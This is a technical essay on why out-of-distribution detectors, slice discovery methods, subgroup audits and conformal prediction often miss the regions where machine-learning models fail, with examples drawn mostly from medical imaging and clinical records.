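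Larger models reduce these errors slowly. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data. To estimate the best result that any detector could get from its features, they trained a classifier on examples of both familiar and new images. The classifier's AUC was still more than 5 points below perfect, and the best practical detector did worse.

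Another approach measures uncertainty about the model's parameters, for example by training several models and checking where they disagree. Li and colleagues found that this became less useful for detecting new classes as the familiar training data grew, because uncertainty about the parameters shrank. It may be more useful for a rare group, where there is little data to determine the parameters. But it can't help much when two groups have identical inputs, because more data makes all the models converge on the same average of the two groups' answers.

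### Training a model to be unsure

Developers can also use outlier exposure, which trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when given examples of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues tried, but it made the model less accurate on ordinary test images and reduced accuracy by more than 10 points on images with covariate shift, which showed known classes in a different form.

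Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found a similar cost, with some leading detection methods losing about 15% in accuracy after the addition of slight noise. They also offer an explanation. Let L be the loss that training for detection tries to minimise on images of new classes. Its lowest possible value is log K, which it reaches when the model gives all K classes equal probability. For detectors based on the maximum softmax probability, they prove that

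$$\text{loss on shifted images} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L]-\log K\big)^{1/2} - 2d.$$

C is a constant for a given type of model and pair of distributions, and d measures how differently such models can behave on shifted images and on images of new classes. As training makes the model less sure about new classes, the middle term shrinks and the minimum loss on shifted images rises.

The bound matters only if d is small. Zhang and colleagues consider a small d realistic because new classes are so varied that some of their images will resemble shifted images of known classes. They propose a training method that separates different kinds of uncertainty, and report that it detects new classes as well as the best existing methods without losing accuracy on shifted images. The conflict may therefore come from common methods, and better ones may avoid it.

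Losing accuracy on slightly noisy scans, or on scans from a different scanner, is serious for a hospital because doctors want the model to read these images correctly. If outlier exposure makes the model less accurate on them, it can enlarge the set of inputs the model handles poorly while improving the detector's benchmark score.

Adding an explicit class for "anything else" has a different weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters or mice, which were closer to the known classes.

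### Training recipes and the colour of ink

A detector's performance also depends on how the underlying model was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet and differing only in training method. Detection improved as model accuracy rose to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version, and declined slightly above that.

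The decline was small, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between accuracy and detection. The improvement below 76.2% may not be due to accuracy either, because most of the less accurate versions were trained to resist deliberately altered images. The combination of detector and training method had a clearer effect, accounting for 21% of the variation in AUC, more than either did alone. Some newer training methods compress the network's features, which leaves less room between familiar and new images. A hospital that retrains its model to keep up with drift should therefore retest the detector.

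A misleading association in the training data can also make detection worse. Ming, Yin and Li (2022), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, varied how often the background matched the kind of bird in the Waterbirds photographs. They tested the energy score on pictures of land or water without a bird. When the match rose from 50% to 90%, the share of these pictures wrongly accepted as in-distribution rose from 59.9% to 74.4%. That increase is uncertain because there were only four runs per setting, with standard deviations of about 12 points. For unrelated scenes the increase was larger, from 19.7% to 57.4%. The classifier labelled 93.9% of the birdless water pictures as waterbirds. A pneumothorax model might respond to a chest drain in a similar way.

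An object's colour can affect whether a detector flags it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of skin lesions on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on photographs that had them. The Mahalanobis score's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. When an object's colour was unlike that of the lesions, AUC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. It tended to fall more for better detectors, so a small drop does not show that a detector is good.

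The researchers digitally recoloured the charts and found a similar gap, which ruled out one obvious explanation. They also trained models on chest X-rays with the heart darkened. Models trained on normal, bright hearts were better at detecting bright squares added to an X-ray, and models trained on dark hearts were better at detecting dark squares.

They attribute this to colour varying a lot among the training features, because the Mahalanobis score discounts directions with high variance. When they removed the features most sensitive to colour, the gap shrank for several detectors. The misses mattered because the classifier's accuracy was about 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink. They deliberately kept inked photographs out of the training set. If it had included a few, inked photographs would have been a rare sub-population, and the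 detectors would have been even less likely to flag them.

### What the detectors are for

Researchers who build detectors can reply that the detectors were never meant to catch most of these failures. According to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), researchers in the field mainly look for entirely new classes. Krumpl and colleagues define the target this way, as do Zhang and colleagues. By that definition, a hip fracture in an unusual place is still a hip fracture, and a detector that accepts it is working correctly.

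This is a fair defence of the benchmarks, but people also use detectors to decide which predictions to trust. Anthony and colleagues say the purpose of their method is to filter out unreliable predictions, and a hospital could easily assume that an unflagged prediction is safe. That would be a mistake even if the detector caught every new class. Koch and colleagues still recommend checking single inputs in any safety-critical system, because new classes and broken scanners occur.

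Some out-of-distribution scores do find errors on familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well detectors separate correct from incorrect predictions on such images. The maximum softmax probability had an average AUC of 0.85. A score based on the nearest training images had 0.63, and GRAM, which uses statistics of features throughout the network, had 0.50, which is no better than chance. Yet GRAM was one of the best and most consistent detectors of new images. A detector chosen for its ranking on new classes could therefore be useless for finding weak regions.

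| Detector | Correct or incorrect? | New, or familiar and correct? | New, or familiar and incorrect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest training images | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The figures are AUCs. The maximum softmax probability often does not distinguish a new object from a familiar one that the model misclassifies. This is a defect in a detector of new classes, but it may not matter to someone who wants to know which predictions to check.

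A confidence-based detector can find only the errors that the model makes with lower confidence. In the two-threshold example, a model that gives correct probabilities for the mixture assigns its prediction a probability of 95% when the input is between 0 and 1, and 100% elsewhere. All its errors are in that range, so lower confidence correctly shows where errors can occur. But the range also contains a quarter of all cases, and 19 out of 20 of those belong to the large group, for which the model is right. A detector that can flag 5% of all cases can cover only a fifth of the range. It will catch about a fifth of the errors, and 95% of its flags will be for correct predictions.

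### When nobody knows the support

The flag-rate limits don't depend on where the support of the training distribution ends, but labelling a particular input "in" or "out" requires a boundary. Density is the usual guide, and it depends on how the data are expressed, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a blood measurement is spread evenly between 1 and 10, so that every value has the same density. If a laboratory reports the logarithm instead, the density for a measurement of 10 becomes ten times the density for a measurement of 1. A density threshold could now flag the low values, even though the patients and the information are the same.

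In high dimensions, a case can also have high density and still be very unusual. For 1,000 independent measurements, each following a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where all of them are 0, but almost every real case lies about 32 units (the square root of 1,000) from that point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore checks whether inputs are typical, meaning that their density is close to what the model's own samples usually have. This worked in many cases where density alone had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

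*GradPCA* avoids the boundary problem by defining "in-distribution" as the inputs that the model can classify correctly. Under this definition, weak regions would be at least partly out-of-distribution. This matches what users care about, but finding the ordinary-looking inputs that a model gets wrong requires labels. Anthony and colleagues argue that nobody can fix an absolute boundary in advance, because doing so would require a perfect detector.

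Outsiders usually can't check what data a large web-pretrained model was trained on. Testing such a model on a supposedly new class means little, because it may have seen thousands of examples of that class. Anthony and colleagues excluded these models from their study because the training data probably included their test images or similar ones. Krumpl and colleagues used only ImageNet models for a similar reason.

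Users of these models rarely know what share of the training data came from a particular dialect, disease or country, so they can't calculate the ceiling a/p for it. They also may not have a sample of the training data for setting a threshold. They can use their own reference set, such as last year's patients or questions, but then a flag means only that a case is unlike the reference set, and the model may be weak on the reference cases too. For example, if a school in Ghana built a reference set from local exam questions, the detector would not flag similar questions. Yet Ghana was one of the countries where *INCLUDE-2.0* found the largest shares of questions on which leading models did no better than chance.

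## Finding weak regions when labels are available

Once developers have the true outcomes for a set of test cases, they can look for weak regions by comparing the model's error rates across groups. The simplest way is to group the cases by a recorded attribute, such as sex or age. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. On 22,281 test images, the network was 88% accurate for men and 87% for women, but 91% accurate for patients aged up to 60 and 84% for older patients.

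This works only if someone has recorded the relevant attribute. Pacemakers were common in one of the groups where the network did worst, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, even though the dataset is one of the most thoroughly annotated of its kind. Bissoto and colleagues also cite a review of US-approved medical AI devices, in which fewer than 19% reported on age groups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity.

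Experts can add missing labels by hand, as a radiologist did for the hip fractures, but only for the subtypes they think of. They can also look through a model's errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the role of chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a rare but dangerous subtype may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery automates part of this search. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice S as a subset where the expected loss exceeds the average by more than a chosen margin ε:

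$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid S] > \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] + \varepsilon.$$

The cases in a slice should also have something in common, because otherwise a list of the model's errors would qualify. The search needs data from outside the training set, because a large network often fits its training cases almost perfectly and leaves few errors to learn from.

Most methods follow four steps:

1. Represent each case as a list of numbers. For an image, these are usually features from a neural network. For a patient record, the columns will do.
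2. Divide the cases into clusters with similar numbers, or search for combinations of attributes.
3. Compare the error rates of the resulting groups.
4. Have a person look at the worst groups and work out what their members share.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means clustering to the classifier's features for all test images with the same label, using two to five clusters. K-means places k centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats the last two steps. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters whose error rates differed most, considering only clusters with more than 100 images. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

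For pneumothorax, chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. A radiologist comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference quickly. On the bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the findings. Degenerative disease, the finding the model handled worst, made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

A search of patient records can return groups that already have a description. Subbaswamy and colleagues used 60,998 hospital stays to test a model that predicts patient deterioration. Their method first finds the 10% of cases where the model is expected to do worst, given 91 attributes such as age and other illnesses, and then learns short rules describing them. It returned 13 groups. The lowest AUC among them was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, compared with 0.986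 overall.

That difference is too large to be chance, but patients who are easy to rule out may have raised the overall AUC, as with the sepsis scores.

An exhaustive search through 34,716 groups defined by at most two attributes returned 748, many of which contained nearly the same patients. The faster method returned 13, which are much easier to review. In simulations with one planted weak group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and the faster method 83% of the time.

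### Domino and its successors

Domino and Spotlight, both from 2022, were influential early methods for images. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe a simplified Domino in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. It takes features z from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions, and combines them with the tested model's predictions ŷ. It then fits a mixture of groups $S_j$ in which the score of case i is

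$$\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

A larger γ gives the predictions more influence over the grouping. The original Domino also used the true labels. The simplified version leaves them out so that it can sort new cases before their outcomes are known. Comparing error rates still requires the outcomes.

Bissoto and colleagues (2026) fitted 15 groups on one set of X-rays and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on the records.

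The 61% accuracy is less alarming given that the results for the whole test set imply that only about 60% of the network's positive predictions were correct. The network called nearly every image in that group positive (sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.02), so its accuracy there is essentially the share of its positive predictions that were correct. The clustering seems to have gathered the network's positive predictions into one group, which it could do because the predictions were among its inputs. No other group had an AUC significantly different from that of the remaining images.

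The 2025 paper's most extreme result may have the same explanation. The model was 5% accurate on a group of 738 skin lesions. Since 721 of them were benign, it must have classified about 95% of the benign lesions as malignant.

Other groups are more informative for doctors. In one where heavy men were overrepresented, the network detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. Some differences had no explanation in the records. Sensitivity was 39% in one group and 15% in another, even though the two had similar profiles and many visible tubes and other devices.

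The groups also depend on the features. Four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases when the features came from a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text, but none were with the original CLIP.

Real data have no agreed set of correct slices, and *HiBug2* (2025) points out that people may label the same set of cases in very different ways. Researchers therefore often test these methods on slices they have planted. Bissoto and colleagues added bright lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, and the clustering separated all four combinations, but they had made the marks strongly predictive of disease. For scoring, *CB-SLICE* (2026), which describes slices by recognisable concepts, prefers a measure that rewards slices containing a single kind of failure, and acknowledges that this can favour many small slices over a few large ones. Small slices are easier to explain, but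 their error rates are noisier.

### Predicting the missing records

Developers can also reconstruct the missing attributes. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li and colleagues propose CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as age band, sex or image quality from the image. It corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with real records. Developers can then compare error rates across the predicted groups.

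Without the correction, wrong group assignments make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% in one group and 30% in another of the same size, and an attribute predictor assigns 80% of each group correctly. If the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the predicted groups will have error rates of 14% and 26%, so the measured gap will be 12 points instead of 20.

On photographs of the retina, CAPRA's groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to failure in 83% of cases, compared with 38% for plain clustering of the images. On skin lesions, the figures were 82% and 29%. On chest X-rays, CAPRA reached 71%, plain clustering 72%, and a method that clusters heat maps of what the classifier responds to 84%. The attribute most closely tied to failure was age for the retina photographs and the lesion's location on the body for the skin images.

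CAPRA's groups have names, so a doctor doesn't have to interpret them. But someone has to choose the attributes in advance and find real records for some of the cases. CAPRA would not have revealed the chest drains unless someone had listed them as an attribute.

### Clustering X-rays by frequency content

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) argues that searching a model's features can miss weak regions. A network learns to ignore variation that doesn't help predict the label, such as differences in sharpness or sensor noise. Those differences may still cause errors, but clustering can't separate sharp images from blurred ones if their features are similar.

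They therefore cluster the images by frequency content. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine detail and noise. A Fourier transform F gives the strength of each frequency, and averaging over all directions gives a profile

$$P(r) = \text{average of } |F(u,v)| \text{ over points with } \sqrt{u^2+v^2}=r.$$

The clustering compares the shapes of these profiles and ignores their overall level, so a uniformly stronger signal makes no difference.

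Halimi and colleagues trained classifiers for three lung conditions on images from one American hospital and tested them on four datasets, three of them from elsewhere. The AUC varied more between frequency clusters than between random clusters of the same sizes and disease proportions, in some cases nearly twice as much. This is good evidence that frequency content is related to performance, because the control rules out small or unbalanced clusters as the explanation.

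Their most striking figure is weaker evidence. In one outside dataset, the worst slice for fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.645, while groups based on age, sex and camera view had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863. The slice appears to be a leftover group that pools all clusters with fewer than ten images, so its members may have little in common except being unusual. On new images from the training hospital, the model did not do markedly worse on the leftover group than on the others. The method may therefore be better at finding images unlike the training data than at finding weak regions within the training distribution, although some ordinary clusters at the training hospital also differed in AUC.

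The argument about suppressed signals doesn't apply to every failure. The pneumothorax model relied on chest drains, so its features encoded them and k-means could find them. Domino takes its features from a separate model, which avoids part of the problem, but that model may also have learned to ignore sharpness.

### SHIFT: where accuracy fell, and how

When a model moves to a new site, it may perform worse for some subgroups of patients than it did before. Singh and colleagues used a test called SHIFT to find such subgroups in their readmission study. The user first sets a minimum group size, as a share of cases at both sites, and a tolerated loss τ, so that the test doesn't flag tiny groups or trivial changes.

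The first stage asks where accuracy fell. It has separate tests for covariate and outcome shift, based on the same division of the loss as before but applied within groups. With $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ again the expected loss at the old and new sites for cases with input x, the outcome test starts from the hypothesis that

$$E_1[Z_1 - Z_0 \mid X \in A] \le \tau \quad \text{for every large enough group } A.$$

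Nobody can check every possible group, so SHIFT splits the data. On one part, it fits models of $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ and groups the inputs whose estimated increase in loss is greater than τ. On the other part, it tests whether the loss in that group rose by more than τ, after correcting for errors in the fitted models. The covariate test checks for a group in which the mix of cases has moved towards those that were already difficult.

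In the earlier example of simple and complex patients, the error rate for complex patients rose from 20% to 30% at the new site. SHIFT could flag these patients with a tolerance of 5 points if it had enough data, but it should flag nobody with a tolerance of 10 points.

If the first stage finds a group, the second tests explanations for the loss. For each small set of variables, it tests whether a shift in those variables alone can explain the loss, to within τ, in every large enough group. SHIFT flags a set when the test fails to reject that explanation. With too little data to rule out wrong explanations, it may flag several of them.

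In simulations with 8,000 cases per site, SHIFT detected an outcome shift confined to one group in 56% of runs and a covariate shift in 94%. The better of two general-purpose tests detected them in 26% and 46% of runs, respectively.

For the health insurance model moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, the second stage showed that demographic variables could explain the losses from both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues then used those variables to update the model for the affected subgroup only. Overall AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 after ordinary retraining, though the margins of error overlapped. In the readmission study, the number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of shift. When one variable leads for both, it can mean that sites define the variable differently, as they did in that study.

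### How bad the worst slice looks by chance

SHIFT finds a group on one part of the data and tests it on another because the worst of many groups looks bad by chance, even when the model is equally accurate in all of them. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) simulated 100 groups of 50 people with a model that is truly 80% accurate in every group. In that setting, the worst group will on average appear about 65% accurate and the best about 93%, an apparent gap of 28 points.

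The following table gives the average error rate of the worst slice when the true error is 20% everywhere and the slices don't overlap.

| Number of slices | 50 cases in each | 500 cases in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 23% |
| 100 | 35% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 26% |

Small slices do most of the damage. Searching 1,000 slices of 500 cases exaggerates the worst error less than searching ten slices of 50.

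Lum and colleagues show that common summaries of the differences between groups share this problem. For the variance across K groups, the expected excess has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group k's result. In the simulation, the true variance is zero and the second term is 0.0032, so the groups' accuracies typically differ from the mean by 5.7 points through chance alone. Developers can subtract an estimate of this term. If they compute margins of error by resampling the data, they have to subtract more, because resampling adds a second round of noise. On census data, an uncorrected analysis indicated clear differences by race and by age in how often a model identified high earners. After the correction, the data were compatible with no difference.

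Significance tests also need adjusting for the number of slices tested. If a developer tests 100 equally good slices at the usual 5% level, about five will look significantly worse or better than average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.05%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but makes real gaps harder to detect. Bissoto and colleagues used it for their X-ray groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The procedure ranks the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r whose p-value is no more than qr/L, where q is the permitted share, and flags the first r groups.

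### Confirming a slice on new cases

These corrections require a list of the groups tested, which is rarely available when a clustering algorithm or a person browsing through errors finds the slices. A developer can instead find slices on one part of the data and test them on the rest, as *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) recommends when the number of possible groups is unlimited. For example, the developer can use a decision tree to divide the first part into groups, then check on the second part which groups really have higher error. If the developer tests only five slices at an overall level of 5%, the Bonferroni level is 1% for each, however many slices the search considered.

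In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, on questions about long documents and examined 34 properties of the questions. In the first part of the data, 20 of the properties were associated with a difference in error rate of at least 10 points. The researchers then shuffled the properties among the questions to see what differences chance could produce, and only one of the 20 stood out from the shuffled results. Questions dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the others in the first part of the data, but the difference was only 5 points on the held-out questions.

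A strong pattern can pass the same check. In a task the researchers built, the model had to find a code in a set of tables. When this took three chained lookups instead of one, the error rate was 67 percentage points higher in the first part of the data and 48 points higher in the second.

But a slice that fails the check may still have a real gap. With 55 to 80 cases in each part, a true gap of 15 points passed both stages in only 4% to 10% of simulations. A gap had to be at least 36 points to pass about 80% of the time.

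Confirming that a slice is weak takes more labelling when the slice is rare. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a slice's error rate is above 20% when it is really 30%, a developer needs about 110 cases from the slice, even if no other slice is being tested. If the slice makes up 1% of patients, the developer has to label about 11,000 new cases, in addition to those used to find the slice.

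## Judging a single case without its label

A hospital needs a score for a single patient that doesn't depend on the outcome, because it can't label thousands of new cases before acting on today's prediction. Out-of-distribution scores and the model's own confidence don't require the outcome, but both miss many regions of the data where the model performs poorly. Data-SUITE, which Seedat and colleagues proposed for in-distribution heterogeneity, instead measures how well a patient's features fit the patterns among features in the training data.

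### How Data-SUITE scores a case

Data-SUITE needs only the inputs of the training cases and works without the model that predicts the outcome. It has four steps:

1. Fit a copula to the training data and draw as many synthetic cases from it as there are real ones. A copula describes how features vary together, separately from how each varies alone.
2. Compress each case x into a shorter list of numbers f(x) with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which cases vary most. Seedat and colleagues halve the number of features.
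3. For each feature i, train a regressor $g_i$ to estimate the feature's value from f(x), and a second model $\sigma_i$ to predict how large the error will be.
4. Turn each estimate into an interval with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out cases to decide how wide the interval should be.

The fourth step calculates a scaled error for each of n held-out calibration cases:

$$\gamma_i(x) = \frac{|x_i - g_i(f(x))|}{\sigma_i(x)}.$$

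It then sorts these errors and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the critical value $\epsilon_i$. Seedat and colleagues set α to 0.05, so with 99 calibration cases $\epsilon_i$ is the 95th smallest error. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, and has a 95% chance of being no larger than $\epsilon_i$. The interval is therefore

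$$[l_i(x),\, r_i(x)] = g_i(f(x)) \pm \epsilon_i\,\sigma_i(x).$$

Two scores summarise the intervals. With d features, where feature i ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$, they are

$$\nu(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\big[x_i \notin [l_i(x), r_i(x)]\big], \qquad \Delta(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{r_i(x)-l_i(x)}{b_i-a_i}.$$

A case is "inconsistent" if more than half of its features fall outside their intervals (ν > 0.5). Its uncertainty Δ is the average width of its intervals, each as a share of its feature's range.

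Suppose a prostate cancer patient has three recorded features, each with a critical value of 2: age, PSA (a blood protein that tends to rise with the disease) and tumour grade.

| Feature | Range | Patient's value | Estimate | Predicted error | Interval | Width as share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 37–95 | 70 | 66 | 4 | 58–74 | 0.28 |
| PSA | 0–98 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5–45 | 0.41 |
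| Grade | 1–5 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.8–3.4 | 0.40 |

Only the PSA falls outside its interval, so ν is 1/3 and the patient does not count as inconsistent, even though a PSA of 60 is far above the expected range. The uncertainty is the average of the last column, 0.36. Users rank the cases by Δ and choose what share to treat as uncertain, rather than applying a fixed cut-off.

### Results on three datasets

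Seedat and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with three correlated features, adding noise to half of the test cases. A regression model's mean squared error was 0.89 overall, 0.20 on the 100 cases with the narrowest intervals, and 2.32 on the inconsistent ones.

For the real datasets, they trained a random forest to predict the outcome and ranked the test cases by uncertainty. They compared the forest's accuracy on the most certain 5% of cases with its accuracy on the most uncertain 5%, repeated this for 10%, 15% and so on up to 100%, and averaged the 20 differences.

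| Prediction | Training data | Test data | Average gap, Data-SUITE | Average gap, best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer | American patients | British patients | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Income over $50,000 | Half of the Adult census data | The other half | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Rise or fall in electricity price | 1996 | 1997–1998 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Data-SUITE had the largest gap on all three, though on the cancer data its margin of error overlapped with the runner-up's. The uncertain British patients tended to have higher PSA and more additional illnesses than the certain ones. In the income data, the typical case was a young, single white man in the certain group and an older, married Black woman in the uncertain group.

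The income result, an average gap of 0.64, is hard to interpret. Above 50%, the "most certain" and "most uncertain" sets overlap, and at 100% they are identical, so even a perfect ranking can't average more than about 0.67. A gap of 0.64 is possible only if the forest was right on fewer than about two-thirds of the test cases. Models usually get about 85% right on this dataset, and at that accuracy a perfect ranking would average only 0.40. Either the test half was unusually hard or the calculation differed from the published formula. The paper's feature lists for the income and electricity data also include the outcome. If the intervals used it, both results overstate what the method can do without labels.

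### Are the flagged cases really in-distribution?

Seedat and colleagues argue that the cases Data-SUITE flags are unlikely to be out-of-distribution, because the flags of four standard detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, overlapped with Data-SUITE's by 1% to 18%. But a detector that flagged 10% of cases at random would also flag about 10% of Data-SUITE's. The low overlap shows that the methods disagree, but not which one is right.

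The detectors may simply be weak. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) cites earlier evidence that many of them fail on tabular medical data. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on intensive-care records, found that detectors worked well on data very unlike the training set, but that detecting data only somewhat unlike it remained an open problem. Some of the uncertain British patients could be only somewhat unlike the training set. The range of PSA values was similar in both countries, which supports the view that these patients were in-distribution, but a patient can have ordinary values for every feature and still have a combination of values that the training set doesn't contain.

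Like out-of-distribution scores, Data-SUITE's scores don't use the outcome, so they can't reveal a shift in the outcome alone. Data-SUITE picked out the later electricity data, where concept drift was likely, but the inputs had also changed. The uncertain cases had higher prices in New South Wales, lower demand and larger transfers of power to or from Victoria.

The 95% guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when they all come independently from one distribution. It fails if the British patients differ from the American ones. It may fail even for American patients when the calibration cases are synthetic, because those cases come from an estimate of the distribution. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025), which also calibrates with synthetic data, explicitly allows the synthetic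 and real distributions to differ. A failure of exchangeability does less harm when the aim is to flag differences, because a value outside its interval is then the signal the user wants. But it makes the stated 95% unreliable at a new site.

In two medical studies that used conformal prediction, coverage fell well below its target on new data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on test patients from the original dataset, but only 21% to 25% on a sample of hospital records used as a stress test. The drop was smaller in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer. Methods with a 95% target reached at most about 85% on a second group of patients, and correcting for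 covariate shift didn't raise coverage to the target.

### Average coverage can hide a badly covered group

When the target is the outcome, conformal prediction gives a range of values or a set of possible labels. The ranking argument is the same as before, and it works with any model. But it guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. If the intervals contain the true value for 95% of cases in nine-tenths of the population and 45% in the remaining tenth, coverage is still

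$$0.9(0.95) + 0.1(0.45) = 0.90.$$

The ceiling on a detector's flags also applies to the intervals' misses. If the intervals miss a share α of all cases, they miss at most α/π of a group that makes up a share π of the population. With 90% coverage overall, any group that makes up half the population must therefore have at least 80% coverage, but a group that makes up 10% could have none.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that, in a collection of skin lesion images, overall coverage met the target only because harmless moles had more coverage than necessary. Every other type of lesion, including melanoma, had too little.

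The same problem occurs in regression. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested several methods on new data that overlapped with the training data. Standard split conformal prediction, which gives every case an interval of the same width, covered 89% of cases on average and 79% in the worst subgroup. Two methods that adjusted to the shift covered 94% and 95% on average, and 90% and 91% in the worst subgroup.

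Not every dataset has large gaps. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports fairly stable coverage across most subgroups of patients with skin or mouth lesions, but it gives no margins of error.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

Patients would prefer conditional coverage, meaning that the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value for someone with exactly their record. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate an earlier result that rules this out in general. If a method guarantees conditional coverage from a finite sample, whatever the distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. When the features are continuous,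 every input has zero probability of occurring exactly.

When measurements are continuous, a new patient's exact record has almost certainly never occurred before. Without assumptions about how smoothly outcomes vary, the distribution of outcomes could jump at that record. An interval that must be right however the outcomes are distributed there has to include nearly every possible outcome.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One crude solution is to use intervals that miss at most 0.05δ of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one subgroup of share δ, the miss rate there is at most 5%. For δ = 0.1, this means using 99.5% intervals for everyone. They proved that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the distribution.

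How much wider the interval must be depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% one. If large errors are more common than that, the increase is greater. The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions, or that guarantee coverage only for groups named in advance.

### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest such method is Mondrian conformal prediction, which sorts the calibration errors separately within each group. This works if the groups are large. If a group has n calibration cases and the threshold is the kth smallest error, a new case from that group has a k/(n + 1) chance of being covered. A 95% target therefore requires at least 19 cases. With nine cases, setting the threshold at the largest observed error gives only 90% coverage, so a valid 95% interval would have to be infinite.

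Alzheimer's disease is a hard test because the patients of most concern are few and difficult to predict. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, forecast brain and cognitive measurements for 400 patients in one cohort and 658 in another. They chose a high-risk group for each attribute before looking at the results. A standard method missed its coverage target in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and forecast measurement. The abstract attributes all 57 failures to using a single threshold for the whole population, but in the detailed results that threshold meets its coverage target too often for this to be right. The count seems to include failures of group-wise thresholds.

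A single threshold is too low for a group where large errors are common, and more data doesn't fix this. At a 90% target, the single threshold covered 83% of visits by patients with the most severe symptoms. Group-wise thresholds fail when groups are small, and each calibration set had only about 73 patients. At a 95% target, group-wise thresholds covered 58% of visits by people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, while the single threshold covered 96%.

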